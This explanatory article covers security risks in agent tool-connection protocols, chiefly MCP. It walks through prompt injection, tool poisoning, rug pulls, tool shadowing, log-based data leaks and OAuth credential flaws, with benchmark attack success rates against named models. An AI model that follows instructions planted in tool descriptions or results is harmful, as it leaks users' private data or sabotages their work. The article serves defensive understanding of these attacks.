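# Security risks of agent tool-connection protocols and how to revoke agent access

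## What are tool-connection protocols, and how do they give an agent access?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function that the program can run when the model selects it, such as a database query, a file search or a call to an online service. Tool-connection protocols are shared rules for offering tools, so that one company's agent can use another's tools without either company writing code for the other. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An agent that connects through MCP usually acts with the credentials of a person or an organisation. If the agent goes wrong, the harm it can do depends on what it can access through those connections and how quickly somebody can close them.

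A language model by itself only produces text. In an example from *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. The model doesn't receive the result of each step, so it produces guesses. Tools let the model carry out the steps and receive the results, but before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of 10 applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application implements one side and each tool implements the other, for a total of 110 implementations.

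The MCP client is the part of the AI application that makes requests, and the MCP server is the program that offers tools or data.

### Origin and scale

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra pitched an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic, and the two spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, along with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Postgres and other systems (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Remote servers and the first authorization rules followed in March 2025. In December 2025, MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

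The same foundation now hosts Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that connects agents to one another instead of to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), each agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to that agent.

MCP has grown fast. Developers build clients and servers with its software development kits (SDKs). Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* listed 64,935 servers in the official registry on 15 November 2026. A year earlier, the registry had close to 2,000.

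Download counts and registry entries don't measure how much agents use MCP, because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly and a registry entry shows only that someone published a server. Tool calls are a better measure, where companies disclose them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, though OpenAI was widening ChatGPT's support for MCP at the time, and the foundation gives no absolute number. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that its Claude directory had over 950 servers in July and that millions of people used them daily. In November, Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) reported more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. The two figures may well count different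 things, though tenfold growth in four months is possible.

### An assistant with two connections

Take an assistant that a software company gives to its release managers. It reads the company's issue tracker, a running list of bugs and requests to which customers as well as staff can add entries. It writes to the company calendar. It has one credential for each:

- For the tracker, the assistant uses an MCP server that runs on the manager's own laptop. That server holds an API key, a long secret string that the tracker issued.
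- For the calendar, it uses a remote MCP server that the calendar's vendor runs. The assistant presents an access token there, a short-lived credential that it obtained after the manager approved the connection in a browser.

The manager types a request: find the issues that are blocking Friday's release, and book a meeting with the people assigned to them.

### One exchange, step by step

Before the model can act on that request, the client sends each server a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The tracker server might offer `search_issues` and the calendar server `create_event`. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to vary the list with the caller's credential, so that a caller with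 narrow permissions sees fewer tools.

The application then puts these entries into the model's context, the text that the model reads each time it produces output. A tool description is meant to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it. The server's author writes this description, so the model reads text that came from neither the user nor the assistant's developer. Servers can now supply more of this text. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers ship skills, which are packaged instructions for the model, alongside their tools.

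Next, the model chooses `search_issues` and writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Writing the request doesn't run anything. The application reads it and either passes it on or refuses, and a person can step in at this point. The specification says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. In standards of this kind, "should" is not binding like "must", and an implementer may set the advice aside for good reason. MCP doesn't prescribe how users supervise tools, and a developer can build an assistant that never asks for confirmation.

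If the call goes ahead, the client sends `tools/call` to the tracker server, which checks the arguments, queries the tracker with its API key and returns the matching issues. If the server first needs more from the user, it can reply that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the July 2026 release post of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives the example of checking with the user before running a query that would delete data.

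Finally, the application adds the result to the context. The model identifies the assigned people from the issues and selects its next call, `create_event`, which goes to the calendar server under the other credential. Most useful requests take several such rounds. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, preparing someone for a meeting may involve the calendar, recent Slack messages, related emails and documents in Google Drive.

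The text of an issue is in the same context as the manager's request and the descriptions of the calendar tools, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it. If a customer has filed an issue worded as an instruction, the model may follow it, which is the attack known as prompt injection. This can happen even though the tracker's API key cannot write to the calendar and the calendar token cannot read issues.

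### Credentials for local and remote servers

A local server is a program that the AI application starts on the same computer. MCP's first working version had only local servers. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, explained that the user configures the Claude Desktop app to run the server, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the data channels that an operating system gives each program. According to the authorization page of the Model Context Protocol specification, such a server should take its credentials from the environment, the named values that a program receives when it starts. The tracker server gets its API key this way. MCP doesn't set an expiry date for the key or limit what it can do; both depend on the tracker that issued it.

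A remote server runs on another machine and communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web. For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, the standard that lets a user or organisation grant a program limited access without sharing a password. Authorization is optional, however, so an MCP server may answer anyone who can reach it. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), authorization was often an afterthought in early deployments, and many local servers had none.

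OAuth has four roles. For the calendar they fall out as follows:

- The resource owner is the person or organisation entitled to approve access, in this case the release manager.
- The client is the MCP client inside the assistant.
- The resource server is the calendar's MCP server, which accepts or refuses each request.
- The authorization server is the service that issues tokens after the manager has approved. The calendar's vendor may run it, or a separate company may.

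The first time the assistant contacts the calendar server, it has no token, and the server refuses the request. The refusal includes the information the client needs to find the authorization server, and it can list the permissions the request needs. The client sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, where the manager signs in and approves access, so the password never passes through the assistant. The authorization server then sends the browser back with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.

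The client must then attach the access token to every HTTP request. Anyone with a copy of the token can use it, so a short lifetime, such as an hour, limits the damage if it is stolen. To spare the manager from approving access again every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens. The client must not assume it will receive one, and never needs to send it to the calendar server. With a refresh token, the assistant's access lasts far longer than any single access token.

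A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. For example, a calendar assistant's token might let it create and change events but not share the whole calendar with outsiders. Clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later action needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token covering both the old and new scopes. An assistant can therefore end up with many more permissions over time than it had at the start.

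The other property is the audience, the service for which the authorization server issued the token. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and an MCP server must reject any token issued for a different service, so a token for the calendar should not work anywhere else.

### Requests without sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP connection began with a handshake in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. A remote server could also issue a session identifier, which the client then sent with each later request. Jaiswal traces this design to MCP's original use, connecting one application to one local process, where it made sense for both sides to keep track of the connection. The design worked badly once companies ran many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them. Each copy had no record of sessions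 opened by the others, so operators had to route each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

The version dated 2026-07-28 drops both the handshake and the session, which makes the protocol stateless. Each request now carries its protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can first send an optional `server/discover` message to learn what a server supports. The client's name is self-reported, so a server has to use the token to identify the caller.

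The specification treats a credential as part of each request rather than as a property of the connection. To stop the assistant, an administrator has to make the calendar server reject its token on the next request, because there is no MCP session to close.

Some jobs still need memory from one call to the next. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, distinguishes protocol state, which the new version removes, from application state, which servers now keep under explicit handles. A handle is an identifier that the server returns from one call and the model passes back in the next, such as the number of a half-filled shopping basket. Jones warns that a handle which works as "a magic token with unlimited power" only moves the risk. Under the specification's guidance, a server should check the caller's authorization against the handle on every call. On a server without authorization, anyone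 who has the handle can use it, so it needs to be hard to guess and to expire after a set time.

Tasks, an optional extension for long-running work, use the same technique. The server immediately returns a task identifier, and the client checks the job's status later. Jaiswal describes these identifiers as durable, so if a client loses its connection, either it or another copy of the client can resume later.

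These details will change again, since the maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027 and two versions a year from then on, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

### Where the assistant holds access

The release manager's assistant has two credentials, but its access sits in at least six places once it has been running for a while.

| Place | What is there | What it allows |
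| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration file on the laptop | The command that starts the tracker server, the address of the calendar server, and often the tracker's API key in plain text | Starting both connections again; using the key from any machine that can reach the tracker |
| Running process of the tracker server | The copy of the API key that the process received when it started | Reading issues for as long as the process runs and the tracker accepts the key |
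| The assistant's token store | The calendar's access token and refresh token | Writing to the calendar; obtaining new access tokens |
| Running process of the assistant | The access token in use, and a context that may contain handles | Making further calls in the current conversation |
| Authorization server | The record of the manager's approval | Issuing more tokens to the assistant |
| Calendar server | Unfinished tasks and data stored under handles | Completing work that the server has already accepted |

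Changing or deleting one copy does not affect the others. If the manager deletes the API key from the configuration file, the tracker server still has the copy it loaded at startup, and the tracker still accepts it. If the manager also uses the assistant on a second laptop, the first four rows exist twice. The list is kept short in this example because the calendar's vendor runs its own MCP server. If another company ran that server, it would need its own credential to reach the calendar, because the assistant's token is valid only at the MCP server.

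## How can text supplied by a tool misdirect an agent?

A customer with no access to the release manager's calendar may still influence what the assistant does in that calendar by filing an issue in the tracker.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives its whole context, including tool results, as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. It has no separate channel for commands, unlike most database software, which lets a programmer send a command separately from the values it applies to so that a customer's name can never run as a command. The application can put markers around a tool's result, and developers train models to disregard instructions inside them. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the training can fail when the wording is unfamiliar or persuasive. Willison (2025) writes in *Model Context Protocol has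 prompt injection security problems* that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

Filtering out every instruction wouldn't work either. An issue may legitimately include the instruction "Ask the database team before closing this", and the assistant would be less useful if it ignored that. Whether to act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the manager wants, and the model has to infer both from text. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

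When such an attack works, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The customer can't write to the calendar but gets the assistant to do it with the manager's token.

The problem predates MCP. Willison points out that it arises whenever a model has tools and may read untrusted text. A developer who builds a connector by hand also writes its description, but with MCP a stranger may write the description and later change it, and text from several strangers can end up in one context. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematization of Knowledge* that context, metadata and executable instructions coexist "without strong isolation" in many MCP implementations. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*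 that most clients pass a tool's description to the model without checking it, and that the specification doesn't require a check.

### Four routes for hostile text

Suppose the people assigned to Friday's issues live in different countries, so the manager adds a third server, a time-zone converter by an author nobody at the company knows. People often install servers with little checking. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% tell readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without verifying it.

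The converter's author can put hostile text in the tool's description. After an accurate sentence about time zones, the description might include an instruction to fill one of the tool's arguments with unrelated data, such as the text of the open issues. If the model follows it, the converter's server receives that text in an ordinary call. This attack, called tool poisoning, is prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads every description before it chooses a tool, so the text can influence it even if the manager never asks for a time zone. Most applications don't show the manager the full description while the assistant is working.

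A server's author can supply an honest tool description, wait for a manager to read it and approve the server, then change the description a month later. This attack is known as a rug pull. The next time the client fetches the list of tools, the model receives the new version, which the manager hasn't approved. In April 2025, Willison noted that some clients showed users the original description but didn't tell them when it changed. He thought this attack, at least, was preventable, because a client can compare the two versions and alert the user.

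A description can also alter how the model uses another server's tools, which security researchers call tool shadowing. The converter's description might mention the calendar's `create_event` and tell the model to add a particular guest to every meeting. The model then calls the calendar's own, honest tool with an extra guest. The converter's code never runs, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. The calendar server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and has no reason to refuse it. (Gaire and colleagues use the similar term "server shadowing" for a server that imitates a trusted one so that calls go to the wrong place.)

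A tool that works correctly can also return hostile text. For example, `search_issues` may accurately return a customer's issue that contains an instruction. The customer doesn't need to persuade anyone to install anything, only to write where the agent will later read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, and the attack succeeds whenever an agent summarises the email and follows the instruction.

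Reviewing servers before installation helps protect against tool descriptions that are poisoned or that interfere with other tools. It offers little protection against later changes to a server, and none against malicious instructions in an issue submitted by a customer.

### Why hostile text is not enough by itself

If the assistant could only search the tracker and reply to the manager, a hostile issue could make it give a wrong answer, but the assistant couldn't book a meeting or send anything to the attacker. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get text to the model, private data that the model can reach, and a way to send that data out. Willison calls this mixture a "toxic combination".

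The release manager's assistant already had all three before the converter was added. The tracker contains text written by customers, along with material that outsiders shouldn't see, such as unfixed security bugs. If the calendar lets the assistant invite people from outside the company, the assistant can send them that material in an invitation's description. Either connection would be fairly safe alone, but the model can move data from one to the other, and neither server's operator would see anything wrong on its own server.

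Sabotage requires less than data theft does, because the attacker needs only untrusted text and a tool that can do damage. For example, a hostile issue could lead the assistant to cancel Friday's meeting without sending any data outside the company.

The ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. The model can send data to a hostile server in a tool argument, as in the converter example. It can also post the data in a comment on a public issue, or put it in the address of a link, which leaks the data if the user clicks on it. Blocking outside guests in the calendar would prevent one kind of leak but none of these. MCP makes it easy to create risky combinations of tools by accident, because people add connections one at a time and each looks reasonable.

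### The first demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a security company, named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers whose products were susceptible. In its example, the description of a tool that added two numbers included instructions for the model to read a configuration file first and pass the contents in an extra argument. On the release manager's laptop, a file of that kind often holds the tracker's API key.

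Within days, Invariant had a second demonstration, which Willison described on 9 April. Invariant connected an agent to a legitimate server for a personal WhatsApp account and to a malicious server that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server later replaced its harmless tool description with one about the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The model then used that tool to send the user's earlier messages to a number the attacker controlled. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the stolen text was past the right edge of the approval window and Cursor hid the scroll bar by default, so the user would have approved the theft without seeing that text.

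The first large measurement of how often tool poisoning works was probably MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that Huang and colleagues summarise. It tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases in ten categories of risk, built from 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models rarely refused, and even Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Many attacks failed without a refusal, presumably because the model overlooked the instruction or carried it out badly, which isn't dependable protection.

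### Does MCP itself make attacks more likely to succeed?

Willison attributes the problem to giving models tools, whatever the protocol, which leaves open whether MCP makes it worse. Maloyan and Namiot tested this with 847 attack scenarios, 710 adapted from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and 137 written for features specific to MCP. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one condition, the models reached their tools through MCP servers for files, code repositories, a database and Slack, along with a purpose-built hostile server. In the other, they called equivalent tools directly, with the same injected text and prompting strategy.

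| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Injection through sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server ask the client's model to produce text. In the version of MCP that Maloyan and Namiot examined, the server could label its request as written by the user. None of the three applications they inspected (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed the user any difference between these requests and the user's own.

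By these numbers, MCP doubles the attack success rate. Maloyan and Namiot report an increase of 23–41% in their abstract, though the differences in their table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. They blame the protocol's architecture, particularly the lack of boundaries between servers, and propose an extension, AttestMCP, to add them. Missing boundaries would explain why attacks succeed more often as servers are added. The rate was 47.8% with one server, which the attacker controlled, and 78.3% with five, one of which the attacker controlled.

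But missing boundaries between servers can't explain the first row of the table, since that kind of attack needs only one server. The model reads the same hostile text in both conditions, and it isn't clear why how the text arrived should matter so much. An agent that calls its functions directly also puts all their results into one context. Maloyan and Namiot's other comparison, with earlier published results on the same benchmarks, shows a smaller increase of 7 to 15 points. Much of the doubling may therefore come from how they built the two conditions. The rise with the number of servers is easier to believe, because each extra server gives an attacker more tools to misuse and more data to reach.

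### How much depends on the application

The maker of the client, rather than the model's developer, decides what a user sees before approving a call and which files a tool can reach. To see how much these choices matter, Huang and colleagues tested seven clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a local server with poisoned descriptions, then made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. The descriptions were meant to trigger four actions: reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script.

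Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, the researchers rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four attacks. In the file test, it read two sensitive files and passed their contents to the tool in an extra argument, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. The fifth unsafe result came from Cline, a code editor extension, which ran the downloaded script. Huang and colleagues report that both Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed", so that test may be weaker evidence about hidden text than the other three.

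Five of the seven clients didn't check descriptions at all, and the other two checked only partly. Many of the results were safe because the model refused, not because of anything the client did. In the link test, two clients were safe only because they run in a text terminal, where a link can't hide its address behind other words.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Some of their results support this. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Desktop blocked the file attack and Claude Code only partly stopped it. The evidence about Cursor is less clear because it ran with its default setting, which uses several models. The study rates each combination once instead of measuring a success rate over many trials, and a model that refuses once may comply the next time. All seven products have had a year of updates since the study.

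### When the agent completes the task and leaks it too

A user may not notice an attack if the assistant still completes the task as expected. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *Log-To-Leak*. A hostile server offers a logging tool, and a poisoned description contains an instruction for the model to call it after finishing the user's task. The call sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's answer.

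The release manager would see the meeting in the calendar as usual, and the converter's author would receive a copy of the request and the result. The hostile server needs no access to the tracker or the calendar, because the model sends it the information. The attack works only if someone has enabled the hostile server alongside the honest one, the client shows the hostile server's description to the model, and no separate decision blocks the client from making the logging call.

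The researchers ran 555 requests across five servers (GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, YFinance and the browser tool Playwright) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B). The model could use the tools properly in 18 of the 20 model-server pairs. In those 18, the logging call succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and in at least 80% of runs for 15 of them. When the call succeeded, 77% to 96% of the four fields were accurate, depending on the pair. In the other two pairs, GPT-5 with YFinance and GPT-5 with Playwright, the logging call never succeeded because GPT-5 wrote its tool calls in an invalid format. It completed none of the real tasks there either.

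In 16 of the 18 pairs, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. For GPT-5, it fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on Mapbox. A company that judged its agents by whether they finished their work would have missed most of these leaks.

Hu and colleagues also got the attack to work in two commercial products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues had tried a different logging attack on Claude Desktop with the same model, but the model didn't call the tool unprompted. The wording of the hostile description probably explains at least part of the difference. On the GitHub tasks with GPT-4o, a bare instruction to call the logging tool worked 12.4% of the time at best, while the most effective wording worked 66.8% of the time. Two older attack methods worked about 4% of the time. A low success rate can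 therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

### Are more capable models harder to misdirect?

All the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones resist known attacks much better. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a test by the security firm Gray Swan found that an attacker with ten attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time. Gray Swan's current benchmark draws on public competitions in which people tried to inject instructions into leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.7% of the time after ten attempts and 1.0% after fifteen. The rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1% when the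 model controlled a computer through the screen and 0.0% in the scenarios where it called tools.

Other companies' models did worse. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2% of the time after fifteen attempts, and the rates for most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gray Swan tested recent Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers switched on and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, hidden instructions succeeded an average of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.6. When the attacker was the user, the rate for one of them, Sol, was about 0.05%.

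These scores depend on how new the attacks are. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 at its launch. The September card lists the same model at 4.8%, after an update that added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Attackers who adapt succeed far more often than those who use a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which it trains on the test scenarios. Gray Swan recently trained a stronger version for longer on coding. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well or get 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no safeguards specific to prompt injection. Professional testers developed the browser attacks against an older Claude model.

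| Model | Coding, earlier Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Screen control | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

The results also vary widely with the kind of work. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026, VentureBeat reported, but when it operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success. The coding result wasn't lasting progress, since the stronger Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

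So are more capable models harder to misdirect? Newer generations are, on the whole, but within a generation capability is a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic ranks below its Opus and Mythos models in capability, has the lowest rate in three of the four columns. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.)

Fable 5.1's coding figures partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's classifier passes it requests that look like hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger Shade test. Every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore be the most robust of the four models, although the requests that the classifier let through could also have been easier to resist. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 itself.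 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to these models on 9 November.

Anthropic's card defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in content that the agent processes during a task, which fits the customer's issue better than the converter's description. The card has no separate figures for poisoned descriptions, and good scores on prompt injection may not carry over to them. A developer can train a model to distrust instructions in a tool's results, but it's harder to train it to distrust tool descriptions because the model has to follow them to use the tools. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, had the lowest leak rate on every server where the comparison was valid. GPT-5 leaked in every run on all three servers where it worked. A poisoned description exploits a model's ability to follow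 instructions, which is part of what makes the model capable.

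## How can an agent's credentials be misused, and what does MCP require to prevent it?

Prompt injection manipulates a model into misusing a valid credential. Other attacks target the credential itself and can work without manipulating a model. For example, a server may accept a token issued for a different service, or a client may send its login secrets to an impostor.

Credential misuse is also easier to prevent, at least in principle. Deciding whether a sentence in an issue is a harmful instruction takes judgement, but a few lines of code can check whether a token has the tracker as its audience. MCP's authorization rules are therefore stricter than its advice on supervising tools. Many of them use "must", but someone still has to implement the checks and turn them on.

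### A calendar token at the issue tracker

So far the assistant has reached the tracker through a local server with an API key. Suppose the company replaces the local server with a remote one run by the tracker's vendor, and the tracker and calendar use the same authorization server, as they might if one vendor owned both. The assistant now has two access tokens from one issuer. In a common format, each token is a signed record of its issuer, user and intended service, what it permits and when it expires.

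Then someone breaks into the calendar's MCP server. That server receives the manager's calendar token with every call, so the intruder can copy the token and present it to the tracker.

| What the tracker server can check | Result for the calendar token |
| --- | --- |
| The signature comes from an authorization server it trusts | Passes |
| The token hasn't expired | Passes |
| The user has an account on the tracker | Passes |
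| The audience is the tracker | Fails |

Without the last check, the intruder can read whatever the manager can read on the tracker, including the unfixed security bugs. The check makes the tracker server reject the token with a 401 error, the same response it gives a caller with no token, so the intruder can reach only the calendar. Scopes might also protect the tracker if it refuses a token that only permits changes to events, but both services could accept a scope with a generic name such as "read".

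The check works only if the token names the right audience. The MCP client must put the MCP server's address in a field called `resource` when it requests approval and again when it requests the token, and the authorization server should then issue a token for that address only. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that this works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorization server ignores the field, the tracker server has to reject the token or find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it. An operator may be tempted to skip the check instead to get the connection working.

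The `resource` field also protects against a server that was malicious from the start. Suppose the time-zone converter is now a remote server that names the calendar's authorization server as its own. The manager signs in on a familiar page, and the converter receives a genuine token. But the calendar will refuse that token because the client requested it for the converter's address. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project gave this kind of theft as its reason for requiring the field in June 2025.

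MCP has required servers to check a token's audience since that version, but the official SDKs didn't do this by default. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the TypeScript SDK, CVE-2026-111771, that let servers accept tokens issued for another service. The project disclosed it on 20 October 2026. The vulnerability affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the older package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer one, and the update fixes it only if the developer also changes a setting.

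The Python SDK gained a similar option, `validate_token_resource`, on 7 September 2026. According to Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a server that leaves the option unset gets a warning but otherwise works as before, and version 3.0 will turn the check on by default. Developers could always write the check themselves, but more than a year after the rule took effect, those who relied on the official defaults could break it without noticing.

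### Passing a token on to another service

An MCP server is often a thin layer in front of an existing service. The calendar, for instance, had an application programming interface (API) that let other programs use it before anyone connected an agent to it. The quickest way to build the MCP server is to have it forward whatever token it receives from the client to that API unchanged. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

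The Model Context Protocol project's security guide gives several reasons why an MCP server shouldn't forward a client's token to an API. If the API accepts the token, the client, or anyone who steals the token, can call the API directly and avoid any limits or monitoring on the MCP server. The API's log may show requests under an identity other than that of the server that sent them. If the MCP server can't read the token, it can't tell one client from another. An administrator may then be unable to tell from either log which of five agents deleted Friday's meeting. A server that forwards tokens without reading them can also relay stolen ones.

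To call an API, the MCP server must obtain a separate token from that API's authorization server. The assistant's token then goes no further than the MCP server, and the assistant never receives the second token. This requires more bookkeeping, because the server holds tokens for many users on behalf of many AI applications and must record who approved what.

### Proxy servers and consent for each client

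Suppose many AI applications connect to the calendar through a proxy server, an MCP server run by a start-up rather than by the calendar's vendor. Each application registers with the start-up and receives a client ID, which identifies it to the start-up's authorization server. The calendar's own authorization server has no record of these applications and identifies all their requests by the start-up's single client ID.

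When the manager first connects the assistant, the calendar's authorization server asks the manager to approve the start-up's access. The manager agrees, and the authorization server stores a cookie in the browser so that the manager won't have to approve again. An attacker can later register their own application with the start-up and get the manager to click a link that begins a new connection. The authorization server recognises the start-up and the cookie, so it approves the connection without asking the manager. The start-up's server then gives the attacker's application access to the manager's calendar.

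The manager approved access for one application, but the start-up's server used that approval for another. This made the server a confused deputy, like the assistant when it followed instructions in a hostile issue.

According to the security guide, the attack works only if the proxy uses a single client ID, the proxy lets applications register themselves, the other company's authorization server remembers consent with a cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask for consent itself. The start-up may have no control over the single ID or the cookie, so MCP requires the proxy to ask for consent. The proxy must record which applications each user has approved, and must ask about any new one before it sends the browser to the other company's server.

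The consent page must name the application, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the authorization code. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one. The proxy uses a random value, stored in a cookie or session, to match the returning browser to its original request. If it stores that value before the user approves, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

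Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports several critical flaws of this kind in remote MCP servers at well-known organisations, each of which let an attacker take over an account after a single click. Obsidian Security traces them to a gap between the specification, which treats a server as something that accepts tokens, and practice, where developers mostly build proxies because the authorization servers they have to work with weren't designed for MCP. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes another, a confused-deputy flaw in FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, doesn't let unknown clients register themselves, so a FastMCP server that used it acted as the authorization server itself.

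The MCP project bears some responsibility for this pattern. Its March 2025 authorization page described a server that acted as a client to one company and as an authorization server to everyone else. It required the server to keep a secure record of which tokens belonged together, but didn't require consent for each client. The project added that requirement in June 2025, four months before GitLab's advisory.

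Asking the user for approval is only useful if the user can tell which application is asking. An application that registers itself can choose its own name, including the name of the manager's real assistant. Since November 2025, MCP has recommended that an application use a web address as its ID and publish its details there, which proves that it controls the domain. This works less well for applications on a laptop, because they receive the authorization code at a local address and the published details can't prove which program is listening there. An impostor could present the real assistant's ID, and the manager would see the real assistant's name. Authorization servers must therefore show the host name that will receive the code, and should add a warning if that host is local.

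### A code sent to the wrong authorization server

Clients can also mishandle credentials. An MCP client can encounter a new authorization server each time somebody adds a connection, whereas a company's internal website may have used the same sign-in service for years. An attacker may control one of the servers the client encounters. Duende Software (2026) explains that this makes a mix-up attack possible, in which the client confuses one authorization server with another.

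Suppose the manager connects the remote converter, whose authorization server is run by an attacker. That server redirects the browser to the calendar's legitimate authorization server. The manager sees a genuine page and approves, and the calendar's server returns the browser to the assistant with a code. The assistant treats the code as coming from the converter's authorization server and sends it there to exchange for a token, which gives the attacker a code for the calendar.

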